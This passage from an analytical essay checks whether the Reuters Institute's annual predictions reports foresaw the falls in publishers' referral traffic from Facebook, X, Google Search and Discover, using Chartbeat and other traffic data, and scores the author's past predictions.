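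Snapchat, Apple and Twitter had similar schemes. Newman expected social platforms to encourage publishers to post whole stories instead of links, so that users would "neither want, nor need, to leave". His forecast implied fewer referrals. The published survey results covered revenue, video, data and company priorities, and respondents raised the subject only in their comments. One expected more reading to happen on services "over which we have little control". Most respondents could track their own referrals, since 65% said their newsrooms already used Chartbeat.

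A year later, in the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, Media and Technology Predictions 2017* (2017), Newman judged the forecast broadly right. More major sites had adopted Instant Articles during 2016, although video made for social networks and Google's Accelerated Mobile Pages mattered just as much to many publishers.

Publishers did eventually lose most of their Facebook traffic, but for nearly the opposite reason to the one in the 2016 warning. Facebook lost interest in news and scheduled the end of Instant Articles for April 2023. A publisher that heeded the warning might have bargained for better terms on the stories it gave to Facebook, but those terms would have been little use once Facebook no longer wanted the stories.

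### 2018: the news feed change

In the 2018 edition, 44% of the 194 respondents were more worried about the power and influence of technology platforms than a year earlier, and 7% were less worried. Newman linked the worsening view of Facebook to its role in spreading fake news, to video revenue that never arrived, and to a sudden drop in referrals to many news sites since the summer of 2017. He added that many publishers were concerned that Facebook planned to "downgrade news content further in 2018".

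On 11 January 2018, Facebook announced that its news feed would rank posts from friends and family higher, and posts from publishers and other businesses lower. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said a week later that news would probably shrink from about 5% of the feed to about 4%. *What to expect for the media in 2018, according to Reuters* (2018), a summary of that year's edition by the European Federation of Journalists, came out on 12 January, the day after Facebook's announcement.

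The harm from Facebook's algorithm change was visible by the summer of 2018. In *Digital News Report 2018*, a blog post on that June's edition of the Institute's audience survey, Tinworth (2018) listed the harm first among the survey's findings and called it the least surprising.

So the publishers were right about the company, the action and the year. Their concern was the most successful expectation about social traffic in the early editions, but it was fairly easy to get right, because referrals had been falling for about six months and the word "further" shows that publishers expected more of the same. Newman gave no percentage for "many publishers" and no estimate of how much traffic they would lose. The 44% provides neither figure, because it is about the platforms' power in general. A publisher could worry about Facebook's power because Facebook was still sending it so many readers.

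The distrust did not extend to Twitter. Walker reported in the trade publication Press Gazette (*Publishers view Facebook negatively as concerns about big tech companies grow*) that Facebook, Snapchat and Apple had net negative ratings in the survey, while Google and Twitter had positive ones. Twitter's later decline followed a change of owner that executives had no reason to expect in 2017.

### 2019: fewer publishers call Facebook important

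Newman gave one section of the 2019 edition the title "Publishers Look to Wean Themselves off Facebook". Only 43% of respondents thought Facebook would be important or extremely important to them that year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Subscriptions, subsidies, and pressure on platforms* (2019) and to Freeport Press' *The Looming Final Reckoning for Social Media Giants* (2019), a printing company's blog post that quotes Press Gazette. (This is yet another 43%, unrelated to the forecast for search.)

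Respondents were setting priorities here after Facebook traffic had already fallen. One Man and His Blog's *Media Trends 2019* (2019), which covered the edition on the day it came out, referred to "the Facebook traffic collapse" and to the digital-only titles that had stumbled because of it.

Publishers moving to subscriptions also had a reason to give Facebook lower priority even if they expected its traffic to stay level. More than half of respondents (52%) expected subscriptions and memberships to be their main source of revenue in 2019, which Newman called "a huge change of focus for the industry" (Press Gazette, 2019). Readers who follow one link from Facebook and leave bring in some advertising revenue, but few of them subscribe.

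The 2020 edition, with its ratings of how well each platform supported journalism, again recorded opinions rather than expectations about traffic.

### 2022: a small retreat

In the 2022 edition, respondents' planned effort had a net score of −8 for Facebook and −5 for Twitter. They planned to put much more effort into Instagram (+54), TikTok (+44) and YouTube (+43), which the Reuters Institute linked to those platforms' popularity with younger people. Facebook's score is consistent with most publishers planning no change there, so it is hard to treat as a warning that traffic would fall.

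The edition's clearest passage on dependence is about BuzzFeed, Vox and Vice, which had built large audiences through social networks and had recently looked like the future of the news business. Newman wrote that a series of changes to Facebook's algorithm, followed by the pandemic, had damaged their model of free articles supported by advertising. For these companies, Newman predicted mergers to gain scale but did not predict another collapse in social traffic.

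Traffic did fall again during 2022. The Reuters Institute's 2023 edition mentioned the fall, without a figure, as one cause of job losses at digital-born publishers.

### 2023: the decisive edition

In the year after the survey for the 2023 edition, traffic from Facebook to sites in the Chartbeat panel fell 48%, and traffic from Twitter fell 27%. The Facebook fall is the steepest yearly fall for either platform in the figures the reports cite. But the Chartbeat series begins in January 2023, so the fall cannot be compared with the losses after Facebook's 2018 news feed change.

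The respondents clearly meant to pull back from Facebook and Twitter. Facebook's net score dropped from −8 to −30 and Twitter's from −5 to −28. But the chapter on platforms has no survey question about referrals. Its questions about Twitter were whether losing it would be bad for journalism and what might replace it. LinkedIn was the most popular replacement, with 42%, followed by Mastodon with 10% and Facebook with 7%.

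The survey did ask about traffic in general, and 58% of respondents said visits to their sites had been flat or falling over the past year. Among the reasons, Newman discussed readers avoiding the news because they find it depressing or hard to trust, a trend that understandably worried 72% of respondents. This suggests that, just before the largest measured fall in social traffic, the report explained weak traffic mainly by a change in readers and treated Facebook's plans as secondary.

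Social traffic does appear elsewhere in the edition, mostly as a current problem. An unnamed respondent at an American digital-born company that depended on advertising said that revenue from other platforms was down and that the established social networks had "imploded".

The closest thing to a forecast is a passage by Newman headed "Facebook completes its break-up with news". Newman had good evidence. Facebook had already stopped using human editors for its news section, was about to close Instant Articles, and had cut staff who worked with publishers. The company said that posts with links to news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their feeds. Someone who read this passage alongside the net scores could reasonably have concluded that Facebook traffic would keep falling, but not whether it would fall by 10% or 48%, and the size of the fall is what matters for a publisher's budget.

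The net scores for Facebook and Twitter were almost the same, yet traffic from Facebook fell by nearly twice as large a percentage. So even if the scores were an implicit forecast, because executives spend less time on platforms they expect to send fewer visitors, they were a poor guide to the size of the falls.

The difference in volume was larger still. In the 2025 edition, the Facebook chart goes up to 2 billion page views a month, while the chart for X and Instagram stops at 200 million. Facebook was probably sending several times as many readers as Twitter, so executives thinking mainly about traffic would have had much more to say about Facebook. The executives' comments on Twitter were largely about finding stories, contacting sources and building journalists' reputations. They seem to have been reacting to Musk's takeover and younger people's drift towards TikTok at least as much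 as to any expected loss of visits.

### 2024: 63% worried, after the fact

The Institute did not ask directly about social referrals until the 2024 edition, when it asked how worried the respondent's company was "about declines in referral traffic from big social media sites", with Facebook and X as examples. Newman reported that 63% of the 302 people who answered were worried.

This figure measures worry, which is different from a prediction. The question specified no time period and treated the declines as a fact, which they were by the end of 2023. An editor in India told Newman that both platforms were "pretty much dead" as sources of traffic for the country's news organisations. Respondents may have been worried about losses that had already happened, so it is impossible to say how many of the 63% expected more.

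The other 37% weren't necessarily complacent, because some publishers had little Facebook traffic to lose. Gard Steiro, who runs the Norwegian newspaper *VG*, said in the 2025 edition that the company was "deeply relieved" never to have depended on traffic from Facebook's parent company, Meta.

During 2024, traffic fell by a further 32% from Facebook and 31% from X, so the majority who said they were worried had good reason to be. But someone who assumed that 2024 would repeat the previous year would have predicted falls of 48% and 27%. The Facebook figure is too high and the X figure is very close, but both are more informative than the survey answer. A forecast is useful only if it improves on a simple rule like this, and a question about worry can't show whether the respondents would have done so.

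The 2024 edition contains more specific plans. When asked how they would respond to the decline, 77% said they would focus more on their own websites, apps, newsletters and podcasts. 22% said they would cut costs, 20% would try other platforms, 17% would spend more on marketing, and almost one in 15 had no strategy. One European executive admitted to watching the decline "helplessly".

Publishers' most popular response to the fall in traffic was an old idea. Newman had argued in 2016 that most revenue would come from loyal readers, and had expected many publishers to try to break their dependence on platforms in 2018. If the earlier efforts had fully worked, the losses of 2023 would have been less of a concern. Some publishers probably did break that dependence, particularly those with many subscribers, but the industry as a whole was still announcing the same plan eight years after the first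 edition.

### 2025: giving up just before a small recovery

Newman and Cherubini's corresponding question in the 2025 edition was about search, so the evidence on social platforms again comes from publishers' plans. Facebook's net score fell to −42 and X's to −68, and Newman and Cherubini wrote in a chart label that publishers had "pretty much given up on these platforms". The *Guardian*, Sweden's *Dagens Nyheter* and Spain's *La Vanguardia* were among those that had stopped posting on X.

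Referrals to the Chartbeat panel then rose by 9% from Facebook and 15% from X in the year to November 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's 2026 edition. The respondents hadn't forecast a further fall, so they weren't strictly wrong. But nothing in the survey indicated that the decline was about to stop, and the scores were more consistent with it continuing.

Newman and Cherubini reported that many publishers expected more traffic because of Donald Trump's return to the White House. That expectation covered visits of all kinds, so any link to the rise in social referrals is a guess.

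The recovery was small compared with what publishers had lost. If traffic from X fell by 50% in two years and then rose by 15%, it would still be more than 40% below where it started. A publisher that gave up on X at the end of 2024 therefore missed at most a modest gain.

### Why the fall is 67% in one edition and 43% in the next

The 43% figure starts from May 2023 instead of January, uses a larger panel and includes the recovery in 2025.

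If Facebook traffic in January 2023 is set at 100, a 67% fall leaves 33 at the end of 2024, and a 9% rise brings it to about 36 in November 2025. For 36 to be 43% below the level in May 2023, that level must have been about 63 (36 ÷ 0.57). The later starting month and the recovery could therefore explain the whole gap between the 67% and 43% falls only if traffic had already dropped by about 37% between January and May 2023. About three-quarters of that year's total fall would then have come in the first four months.

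If the early decline was slower than that, the rest of the gap must come from the change in the panel. The added sites may have lost less Facebook traffic. The recovery had the smallest effect, since without it the fall since May 2023 would have been about 48% in this calculation instead of 43%.

The yearly figures for Facebook in the 2025 edition are slightly inconsistent with the reported total fall of 67%. A 48% fall followed by a 32% fall leaves 0.52 × 0.68, or about 35% of the original traffic, which is a total fall of 65%. Chartbeat probably measured the second year from January 2024 instead of December 2023, which would omit any drop between those months. The figures for X are consistent, since successive falls of 27% and 31% make a total fall of 50%.

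The 67% figure is the better measure of the whole fall because it starts earlier, but it still leaves out the traffic publishers lost between the summer of 2017 and the end of 2022.

### Did planned effort lead traffic or follow it?

These are the net scores for the main social and video platforms since 2022:

| Platform | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −8 | −30 | −38 | −42 | −23 |
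| X (Twitter) | −5 | −28 | −39 | −68 | −52 |
| WhatsApp | – | – | +61 | +39 | – |
| TikTok | +44 | +63 | +55 | +48 | +56 |
| YouTube | +43 | +47 | +44 | +52 | +74 |
| Bluesky | – | – | – | +38 | −11 |

For Facebook, lower scores came before better years for traffic, the opposite of what should happen if executives could see changes coming. A score of −30 came before a 48% fall, −38 before a 32% fall, and −42 before a 9% rise. For X, the lowest score in the table, −68, came just before traffic rose by 15%.

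The scores fit the past much better. This table sets each year's change in traffic beside the change in the net score between the survey at the end of the previous year and the one at the end of that year:

| Year | Facebook traffic | Facebook score | X traffic | X score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −48% | −8 points | −27% | −11 points |
| 2024 | −32% | −4 points | −31% | −29 points |
| 2025 | +9% | +19 points | +15% | +16 points |

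In all six cases, the score moved in the same direction as the most recent change in traffic. Executives seem to adjust next year's plans to how a platform did this year. That is a sensible way to run a newsroom, but it isn't a forecast of traffic.

Three years of data can't settle the matter, and the smaller changes may be noise. If *m* is the share planning more effort, *l* the share planning less and *n* the number of respondents, the standard error of a net score in a random sample would be:

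√((*m* + *l* − (*m* − *l*)²) / *n*)

The reports don't usually give *m* and *l* separately. But if only 60% of respondents planned any change on Facebook in the 2024 and 2025 editions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be over five points, which is more than the actual difference of four. The 29-point drop for X and the 19-point rise for Facebook are too large to dismiss as sampling error.

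Traffic also can't be the only influence on the scores. X lost a similar share of its referrals in 2023 and in 2024, yet its score fell by 11 points the first time and 29 the second. Newman and Cherubini attributed the worsening score to the network's politicisation under Musk, and said publishers saw it as increasingly toxic and less useful to journalists. The higher scores in the 2026 edition may partly reflect earlier cuts, because a newsroom that stopped posting on X in 2024 can't reduce its activity there any further.

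The strongest evidence that executives foresaw the fall is the drop of more than 20 points for both platforms between the 2022 and 2023 editions. This drop came before the steepest measured fall in Facebook traffic, and publishers who acted on it would have been better prepared. But social traffic was already falling during 2022, and Musk had bought Twitter a few weeks before the survey. The executives were early compared with the Chartbeat series, but probably not compared with their own analytics.

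Publishers probably contributed to the decline by posting less, since fewer links on Facebook mean fewer chances to click, but this doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Facebook's retreat from news explains a 48% fall much more easily than a moderately negative net score does, and traffic from both platforms rose in 2025, after publishers had planned their largest cutbacks.

The scores for the video platforms are almost no guide to expected referrals, because TikTok and YouTube offer few ways to link back to a news site and publishers use them mainly to reach younger people. Instagram is a useful check because Chartbeat does track it. Its referrals fell by 10% in 2023 and by 26% over the two years to the end of 2024, but publishers kept adding effort there, and its net score stayed high, at +39 in the 2024 edition and +43 in the 2025 edition.

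WhatsApp's score of +61 in the 2024 edition had more to do with traffic from links. Meta had just let publishers open broadcast channels in the app, and some early adopters told Newman that the channels already brought them more visits than Facebook and X. The score fell by 22 points a year later, perhaps only because many publishers had already set up their channels.

Bluesky, a network that resembles the old Twitter, had the sharpest reversal. It grew from 9 million registered accounts in mid-September 2024 to 20 million at the end of November, as the Institute was surveying executives for the 2025 edition. Its net score in that survey was +38. Newman and Cherubini were more cautious than their respondents and thought Bluesky was very unlikely to replace X in the short term. A year later its score was −11, meaning more publishers planned to cut their work on Bluesky than to increase it.

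## Did earlier editions foresee the fall in search traffic?

Earlier editions partly foresaw the fall in search traffic. In the 2024 edition, Newman expected AI-written search answers to reduce traffic to news sites over time. In the 2025 edition, 74% of respondents were worried about losing search traffic in the coming year. Both warnings came before search referrals to the Chartbeat panel fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025. The record on Facebook is worse, because the Institute first asked about losses there when about half of the traffic had gone. But neither warning about search included an estimate of how far traffic would fall, and respondents showed no sign of expecting traffic from Google Discover to fall too.

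### 2023: young people search on TikTok

In the early editions, Google looked like the dependable alternative to Facebook. By the 2023 edition, Newman expected trouble for Google's search engine, but he treated it mostly as a problem for Google. According to the Reuters Institute, TikTok was already taking some of Google's lucrative search traffic. A Google executive had said that 40% of young people used Instagram or TikTok, rather than Google's search or maps, to find somewhere to eat. Under the heading "A year of social search?", Newman expected publishers to try to make their journalism easier to find in those apps.

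A news site's search traffic depends on how many searches people make and how often they click through to the site. In 2023, Newman worried that young people would search less on Google, while later fears were mostly about clicks. ChatGPT had come out during the survey period, but in the executive summary Newman presented it as a tool for producing content and didn't mention publishers losing search traffic. This is understandable, since Google had not yet begun its public trial of AI-written answers.

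### 2024: a warning without a date

A year later, Newman gave AI search its own chapter. Microsoft had built AI-written answers into its search engine, Bing, and Google was testing them in more than 100 countries. Newman wrote that these changes were "likely, over time, to further reduce audience flows" to established news sites.

This was Newman's own forecast, and it gave the direction of the change but not its size or a deadline. Newman also thought much would depend on Google, which had about 90% of the search market and had to weigh a business built on links against the need to keep up with its rivals.

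The traffic data showed no fall at that point. The Reuters Institute (2024) labelled the combined line for search and Discover on its chart "bumpy but stable". The bumps look larger than they were because the vertical axis starts at 5.5 billion page views a month rather than zero.

The Institute's question about falling referrals in this edition covered only social media, so the survey didn't measure how worried respondents were about search. The closest evidence is how much effort they planned to put into each platform, and they were keen on search. Google Search had a net score of +49, as Press Gazette also reported, behind only WhatsApp and TikTok. Gard Steiro of Norway's *VG* told Newman that the paper had "untapped potential" to optimise its articles for search engines.

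Newman was warning about search traffic while most respondents who planned a change were about to invest more in it. Both positions were reasonable, because a publisher that has just lost its Facebook traffic needs Google more, even if it fears that search traffic will fall too.

### 2025: three-quarters worried

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. In the survey at the end of that year, Newman and Cherubini asked how worried respondents' companies were about "possible declines in referral traffic from search engines this year". Of the 303 people who answered, 74% said their companies were somewhat or extremely worried. This question was better than the previous year's question about social media because it specified a time period and didn't assume that a decline had already begun.

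Search traffic across the industry apparently did not fall during 2024. Newman and Cherubini found no aggregate decline, and other figures from the time support them. Digiday's *Referral traffic from Google Discover increases in 2024* (2024) used Chartbeat data from about 3,750 sites, roughly twice as many as the Institute's panel. Google Search's share of those sites' traffic rose from 14% to 14.9% in the year to November 2024. IAC, which owns the American magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, said that AI answers appeared in about 20% of searches relevant to its sites, with minimal effect on traffic.

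Some companies were already losing search traffic. Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express*, told a Digiday conference that its search traffic in September 2024 was 25% lower than a year earlier. Some of the 74% may therefore have been worried about a loss they could already see in their own data.

Respondents gave no size for the fall they expected, so nobody can score the 74% against the fall that followed, but they deserve some credit for getting the direction right. Most were worried even though the aggregate data gave them little reason to be, and anyone who assumed that 2025 would repeat 2024 would have expected no fall. But Newman had also reported in the 2024 edition that publishers feared a substantial loss of traffic to AI search, and that year passed without one. People who worry every year will eventually be right, so one success after one false alarm is only modest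 evidence of foresight.

### How far did search traffic fall?

In the 2026 edition, the Reuters Institute reported that search referrals had fallen by 33% worldwide in the year to November 2025. The worldwide and American results also appear in Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, which adds the change since May 2023. With the Institute's figures for Europe, they give this picture:

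| Sites | Nov 2024 to Nov 2025 | May 2023 to Nov 2025 | Implied level in Nov 2024 (May 2023 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | −33% | −21% | 118 |
| United States | −38% | −22% | 126 |
| Europe | −17% | −17% | 100 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If worldwide search traffic in May 2023 is set at 100, a 21% fall leaves 79 in November 2025. That is 33% below the November 2024 level, which must therefore have been about 118 (79 ÷ 0.67). The same calculation gives 126 for the United States (78 ÷ 0.62) and 100 for Europe (83 ÷ 0.83).

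Worldwide, traffic therefore fell by 39 points in a year, but 18 of those points only reversed an earlier rise. In the United States, 26 of the 48 points lost, slightly more than half, reversed an earlier rise. Traffic to European sites had not risen beforehand, so its fall is the same from either starting month.

The Institute doesn't seem to have picked either month for effect. November to November is a normal annual comparison, and according to Digiday, Chartbeat began counting search and Discover separately in May 2023. "Down by a third" and "down by a fifth" both accurately describe the worldwide data, but the first is measured from a high point, and readers should be told that.

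The European figure is the most relevant for judging the respondents, because most of them work in Europe. If they were thinking of their own companies, as they were asked to, the typical loss they were worried about turned out to be nearer 17% than 33%.

American sites also seem to dominate the worldwide total. They make up 31% of the panel's sites, but if search traffic elsewhere had stayed level between May 2023 and November 2024, they would have needed about 70% of the panel's search traffic to raise the total by 18% (18 ÷ 26). Either their share is that large or traffic also rose in countries outside Europe and the United States. An early version of the edition swapped the site counts under the worldwide and American charts, but the Institute has since corrected it.

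### Was November 2024 an election spike?

The US presidential election on 5 November 2024 could explain why search traffic was so high that month, and why the rise was larger in the United States and absent in Europe. Newman had noted in the 2024 edition that elections often give news sites a temporary boost.

A comparison that started a month later doesn't show the smaller fall we would expect if the election was the whole explanation. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), which also used Chartbeat data, reported that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. If traffic had dropped back to its May 2023 level as soon as the election was over, a 34% fall would leave it at 66 in December 2025, compared with 79 in November, which would be a very steep drop for one month.

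More likely, search traffic was high for at least the last two months of 2024. Interest in the incoming Trump administration may have kept it high in December, or it may have been growing for other reasons, as Digiday's figures on search's rising share suggest. The two sets of Chartbeat data may also cover different sites, so the match between 33% and 34% could be partly coincidence.

Neither the Reuters Institute nor Axios separated searches about the election from other searches, which would be the direct test. Axios cites an "off year for elections" as one reason average weekly page views from all sources fell by 6% between 2024 and 2025, but doesn't estimate its effect.

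Axios also reported falls over two years, which aren't measured from the high starting point. Search referrals fell by 22% for large publishers (more than 100,000 page views a day), 47% for medium-sized ones and 60% for small ones (1,000 to 10,000). The figure for large publishers is close to the Institute's worldwide fall of 21% since May 2023. The two should be close because large sites contribute most of the page views in the total. Even "down by a third" greatly understates the fall for small publishers.

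### Other measurements of the fall

All the figures so far come from Chartbeat, but two other organisations also measured a decline. Digital Content Next, a trade body with about 40 member companies including the *New York Times* and Condé Nast, collected figures from 19 of them over eight weeks in May and June 2025. Its chief executive published the results in *Facts* (Kint, 2025). The analytics company Similarweb estimates visits across the web without relying on publishers' own reports. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2025) reports its American figures, and the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) gives a worldwide estimate that isn't limited to news.

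| Measurement | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Content Next, 12 news companies (median) | May–June 2025, against a year earlier | −7% |
| Digital Content Next, all 19 companies (median) | May–June 2025, against a year earlier | −10% |
| Similarweb, search traffic worldwide | Year to July 2025 | −15% |
| Similarweb, US visits from organic search | July 2024 to June 2025 | about −22% |
| Chartbeat, worldwide (Reuters Institute) | Nov 2024 to Nov 2025 | −33% |
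| Chartbeat, worldwide (Axios) | Dec 2024 to Dec 2025 | −34% |

These measurements agree on the direction but not on the size. The ones from outside Chartbeat all stop in the middle of 2025, so they can't confirm a fall of a third by November. The results could differ because the decline grew steeper in the second half of the year, or because the samples were different. Similarweb's American figure also has a problematic starting month, July 2024, when Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race and a gunman's attempt to kill Donald Trump gave people unusual reasons to search for news.

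The low figures for Digital Content Next's members make sense if well-known brands lost less traffic. They are also more credible because the group had an interest in reporting large losses. Kint was calling for restrictions on Google in the American antitrust case over search, and he described the results as "damning", but about a third of the changes the group recorded were gains. Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* (2025) used the same data, but the 25% in its headline is the top of the range in which most losses fell, and the median was 10%.

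One set of Chartbeat data points the other way. *Publisher traffic sources* (Tobitt, 2025), an analysis of 565 American and British news sites for Press Gazette, found search steady at about 19% of their traffic in July 2025. That share can stay level while visits from search fall, if other sources shrink too. Tobitt also says the share includes Discover, which might have hidden a fall in search. But the same article gives Google without Discover as 96.2% of search traffic, which can't be right if the total includes Discover, because Discover was by then larger than the rest of Google. If the 19% leaves Discover out, it is hard to reconcile with a large fall in search before the summer. Most of the drop would then have come in the last few months of the year, or at sites outside this group.

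### Did AI Overviews cause it?

Google disputes that traffic to websites fell sharply. Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks from ordinary results were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. Reid also said Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where the person doesn't quickly return to the results page. Reid attributed reports of dramatic falls to poor methods, isolated examples, and losses that came before Google added AI to search.

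Reid's claim covers all websites, so it could be true even if news sites lost a lot of traffic. Reid also said that people were clicking more on forums, videos and podcasts, and that some sites were losing traffic as a result. Google published no figures with the claim, so it can't be checked. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, noted this and added that AI Overviews had launched in the United States more than a year before Reid's post. A comparison with the previous summer therefore leaves out any traffic that publishers lost in the first months after the launch, as does Chartbeat's comparison with November 2024.

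There is good evidence that AI summaries reduce clicks. CJR cites a Pew Research Center study in which people who saw an AI summary were significantly less likely to click on other links, and clicked on a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. Some of that gap may exist because Google shows summaries for questions that a short answer can settle, and people asking them might not have clicked anyway.

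Examples from Britain's Professional Publishers Association avoid this problem because they follow the same search over time. In one, a lifestyle publisher stayed on the first page of results for a search about getting rid of an insect, and about as many people saw its link as before, but the share who clicked on it fell from 5.1% to 0.6% in a year. The association chose this example for a submission to the competition regulator, so it is probably one of the most severe cases.

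Similarweb's data cover far more searches. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the share of news searches that ended without a click to a news site rose from 56% to nearly 69%. The share that led to a click therefore fell from 44% to about 31%, a relative drop of about 30%. If people made as many news searches as before, that alone would account for a fall in traffic close to the one in the Chartbeat panel. But the data include searches with and without an AI Overview, so they don't isolate the feature's effect.

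AI Overviews may not explain the whole fall. In the 2026 edition, Newman reports that they appeared on about 10% of search results in the United States, and that Google had largely kept them away from hard news. If those results had originally brought publishers an average number of clicks, losing all those clicks would have cut search traffic by only about 10%. Even at Dotdash Meredith's rate of 20%, AI Overviews alone couldn't produce a 38% fall. At that rate, they could nearly explain the 22% fall since May 2023, but only if almost nobody clicked on anything below an overview.

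AI Overviews may have appeared more often on the searches that publishers depend on. Other changes probably contributed too, including Google's separate chatbot-style AI Mode, launched in 2025, and lower interest in news after the election. But differences between types of publisher suggest that written answers played a part. Newman found that publishers of weather, TV guides and horoscopes were more likely to have lost traffic, and non-news companies in Digital Content Next's sample had a median fall of 14%, twice that of the news companies. Newman concluded that it was "not clear" how much of the fall was due to AI Overviews, and the later evidence doesn't settle it.

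### Discover: the loss respondents missed

Respondents to the 2025 edition gave Google Discover a net score of +27, slightly above search, after it grew 12% in 2024. Some publishers had come to depend on it. Digiday reported that on many days most of *Newsweek*'s audience came from Discover, and that it supplied 60% to 70% of Reach's traffic from Google.

Discover referrals then fell by 21% worldwide and 29% in the United States in the year to November 2025, as Tobitt reported from the 2026 edition. Nothing in the published survey answers suggests that respondents expected this. Newman and Cherubini had fairly warned that Discover was volatile, but they did not indicate whether referrals would rise or fall next. They also asked only about "search engines", so it is unclear whether respondents who worried about Google had Discover in mind.

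Publishers lost almost as many page views from the 21% fall in Discover traffic as from the 33% fall in search traffic. According to the 2026 edition, Google Search sent 500 times as many referrals as ChatGPT, and Search and Discover together sent 1,300 times as many. So for every 500 page views from Search in November 2025, there were about 800 from Discover. A year earlier, the figures would have been about 746 (500 ÷ 0.67) and 1,013 (800 ÷ 0.79), so Search had lost about 246 and Discover about 213.

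Discover's fall also depends more on the month chosen. From December to December, Axios put it at 15% instead of 21%, while the fall in search barely changed. Some of the difference may come from the choice of sites, but it also fits Discover's reputation for volatility.

### Less work on search, more on AI platforms

Respondents' plans changed faster for search than for almost any other platform:

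| Edition | Google Search | Google Discover | AI platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +49 | – | – |
| 2025 | +25 | +27 | +56 |
| 2026 | −25 | +19 | +61 |

The 50-point drop for search in the 2026 edition came after the fall in traffic, like most of the changes in the scores for Facebook and X. But the earlier drop, from +49 to +25, came while aggregate search traffic was still stable. It is also too large to be sampling error, because the standard error of the difference between two random samples of this size would be about 7.5 points even if every respondent had planned some change. Together with the 74% who were worried, the earlier drop is the best evidence that executives had started to lose faith in search before aggregate traffic fell.

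But a score of +25 meant that more respondents planned to increase their work on search than to reduce it. A publisher sure it would soon lose a third of its search traffic might have worked harder to keep it or moved staff elsewhere, so the score is compatible with almost any forecast of search traffic.

AI platforms had the highest net score of any platform in the 2025 edition, and only YouTube scored higher in 2026. They have so far sent publishers very few readers. According to Tobitt, ChatGPT supplied 0.02% of the panel's referrals in the 2026 edition and Perplexity supplied 0.002%. Axios found that page views from ChatGPT more than tripled in the year to December 2025, but over roughly the same period publishers lost about 250 times as much ordinary search traffic as ChatGPT sent them in total.

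Any respondents who expected AI companies to replace Google as a source of visits were wrong about the first year. Many respondents probably had other reasons for planning to work more with these companies. Newman and Cherubini noted that OpenAI and Perplexity were offering publishers money as well as citations, and a licensing deal can pay a publisher even if nobody clicks a link.

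## How accurate are the author's own predictions?

Of Newman's 19 predictions about platforms and search in the 2024 and 2025 editions, ten came true, five partly came true, one did not and three were too vague to judge. But all ten that came true were predictions that something already under way would continue. None of the 19 was about how much traffic publishers would get from search engines.

Newman's predictions, made jointly with Cherubini in the 2025 edition, draw on conversations with people in the industry. According to Online Journalism Blog's *Someone asked me about 2016 and 2017. This is what I said* (2016), Newman each year asks a group of people to reflect on the past 12 months and look ahead to the next. The post gives one contributor's answers, with advice to take them with "significant doses of salt".

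In the 2024 edition, Newman thanks 14 people by name for this kind of help. One was from The Newsroom, a start-up whose fact-checking technology appears in a passage about what might happen that year. Another was from the Finnish newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat*, whose AI writing assistant Newman called "a sign of things to come". These contacts help Newman hear about new tools early, but they also mean that some predictions describe things the contributors are already building.

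### How the reports review past predictions

The 2016 edition has the most candid review. It covers the predictions Newman made in January 2015, a year before the Institute's first edition. Newman listed several successes, including the spread of ad-blocking software and more cyber attacks, and two failures. Newman had expected Apple to sell about 20 million watches in the product's first year, which looked like an overestimate, and social media to play a significant part in the 2015 British election.

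The 2018 and 2019 editions also open with a chapter on the previous year, but neither chapter includes a failed prediction. In the 2018 edition, Newman said he had correctly predicted a backlash against technology platforms. He had also predicted, "against expectations", that Donald Trump would keep running his own Twitter account as president.

Newman counted one prediction as correct by reading it more broadly than he had written it. In 2018 he predicted that people would regularly accuse Facebook or Google of censorship, because the companies would remove content that might expose them to fines. A year later, he cited French protesters who said Facebook was suppressing their views and Trump's complaints about bias against conservatives. People did make such accusations, but neither example had much to do with fines.

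These reviews leave out successes too. In 2018, Newman predicted that some publishers would move from video back to text. The 2019 edition has good evidence that this happened, including about 50 job cuts at Vox Media, mainly in social video, but Newman didn't claim credit for the prediction. The reviews seem to be informal recollections, with no sign that Newman goes through the old list item by item.

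By 2024 the review chapter no longer appeared. In that year's edition, Newman recalls correctly predicting that Musk would step down as Twitter's chief executive, and adds that few people could have foreseen the full extent of the turmoil at the company. The prediction was fairly easy, because Musk had publicly promised in December 2022, a few weeks before the 2023 edition came out, to resign as soon as he found a successor.

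In the 2026 edition, Newman recalls predicting the rise of agentic AI, software that can carry out tasks on a person's behalf. The 2025 edition supports this, as Newman and Cherubini expected advances in such agents to be one of the year's most intriguing developments. OpenAI released several agents during 2025. Their main example came from an Apple advertisement in which the voice assistant Siri reminds a woman of the name of someone she has met, but Apple postponed that version of Siri in March 2025.

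Other forecasters have kept a fuller record. In Battelle Media's *Predictions 2015* (2015), a technology writer reviewed their own forecasts for the year and counted seven right, two half right and three missed. But a forecaster isn't an ideal judge of their own work. The writer marked a prediction about advertising technology as correct, citing among other evidence the success of an advertising technology company they chaired.

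### Scoring 19 predictions

The table covers every prediction in the passages about the year ahead in the platform and search chapters of the 2024 and 2025 editions, because selected examples could make any forecaster look good or bad. If a paragraph contains two predictions that could turn out differently, each has its own row. The deadline for each prediction is the end of the year in the edition's title. The evidence comes from later editions and from the public actions of courts, governments and companies.

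| Edition | Prediction | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Publishers focus more on direct traffic | Too vague | No measure or threshold |
| 2024 | WhatsApp becomes much more important for news | Partly happened | Its net score was still +39 a year later, according to Newman and Cherubini, but had been +61 |
| 2024 | News brands and journalists take Threads more seriously | Did not happen | Its net score was −22 a year later |
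| 2024 | Social platforms offer more paid services | Happened | Meta sold ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram in the EU |
| 2024 | More publishers sue AI companies over copyright | Happened | Eight American newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft in April, and Canadian publishers sued OpenAI in November |
| 2024 | Publishers lobby for payment laws if voluntary AI deals fail | Too vague | No definition of failure |
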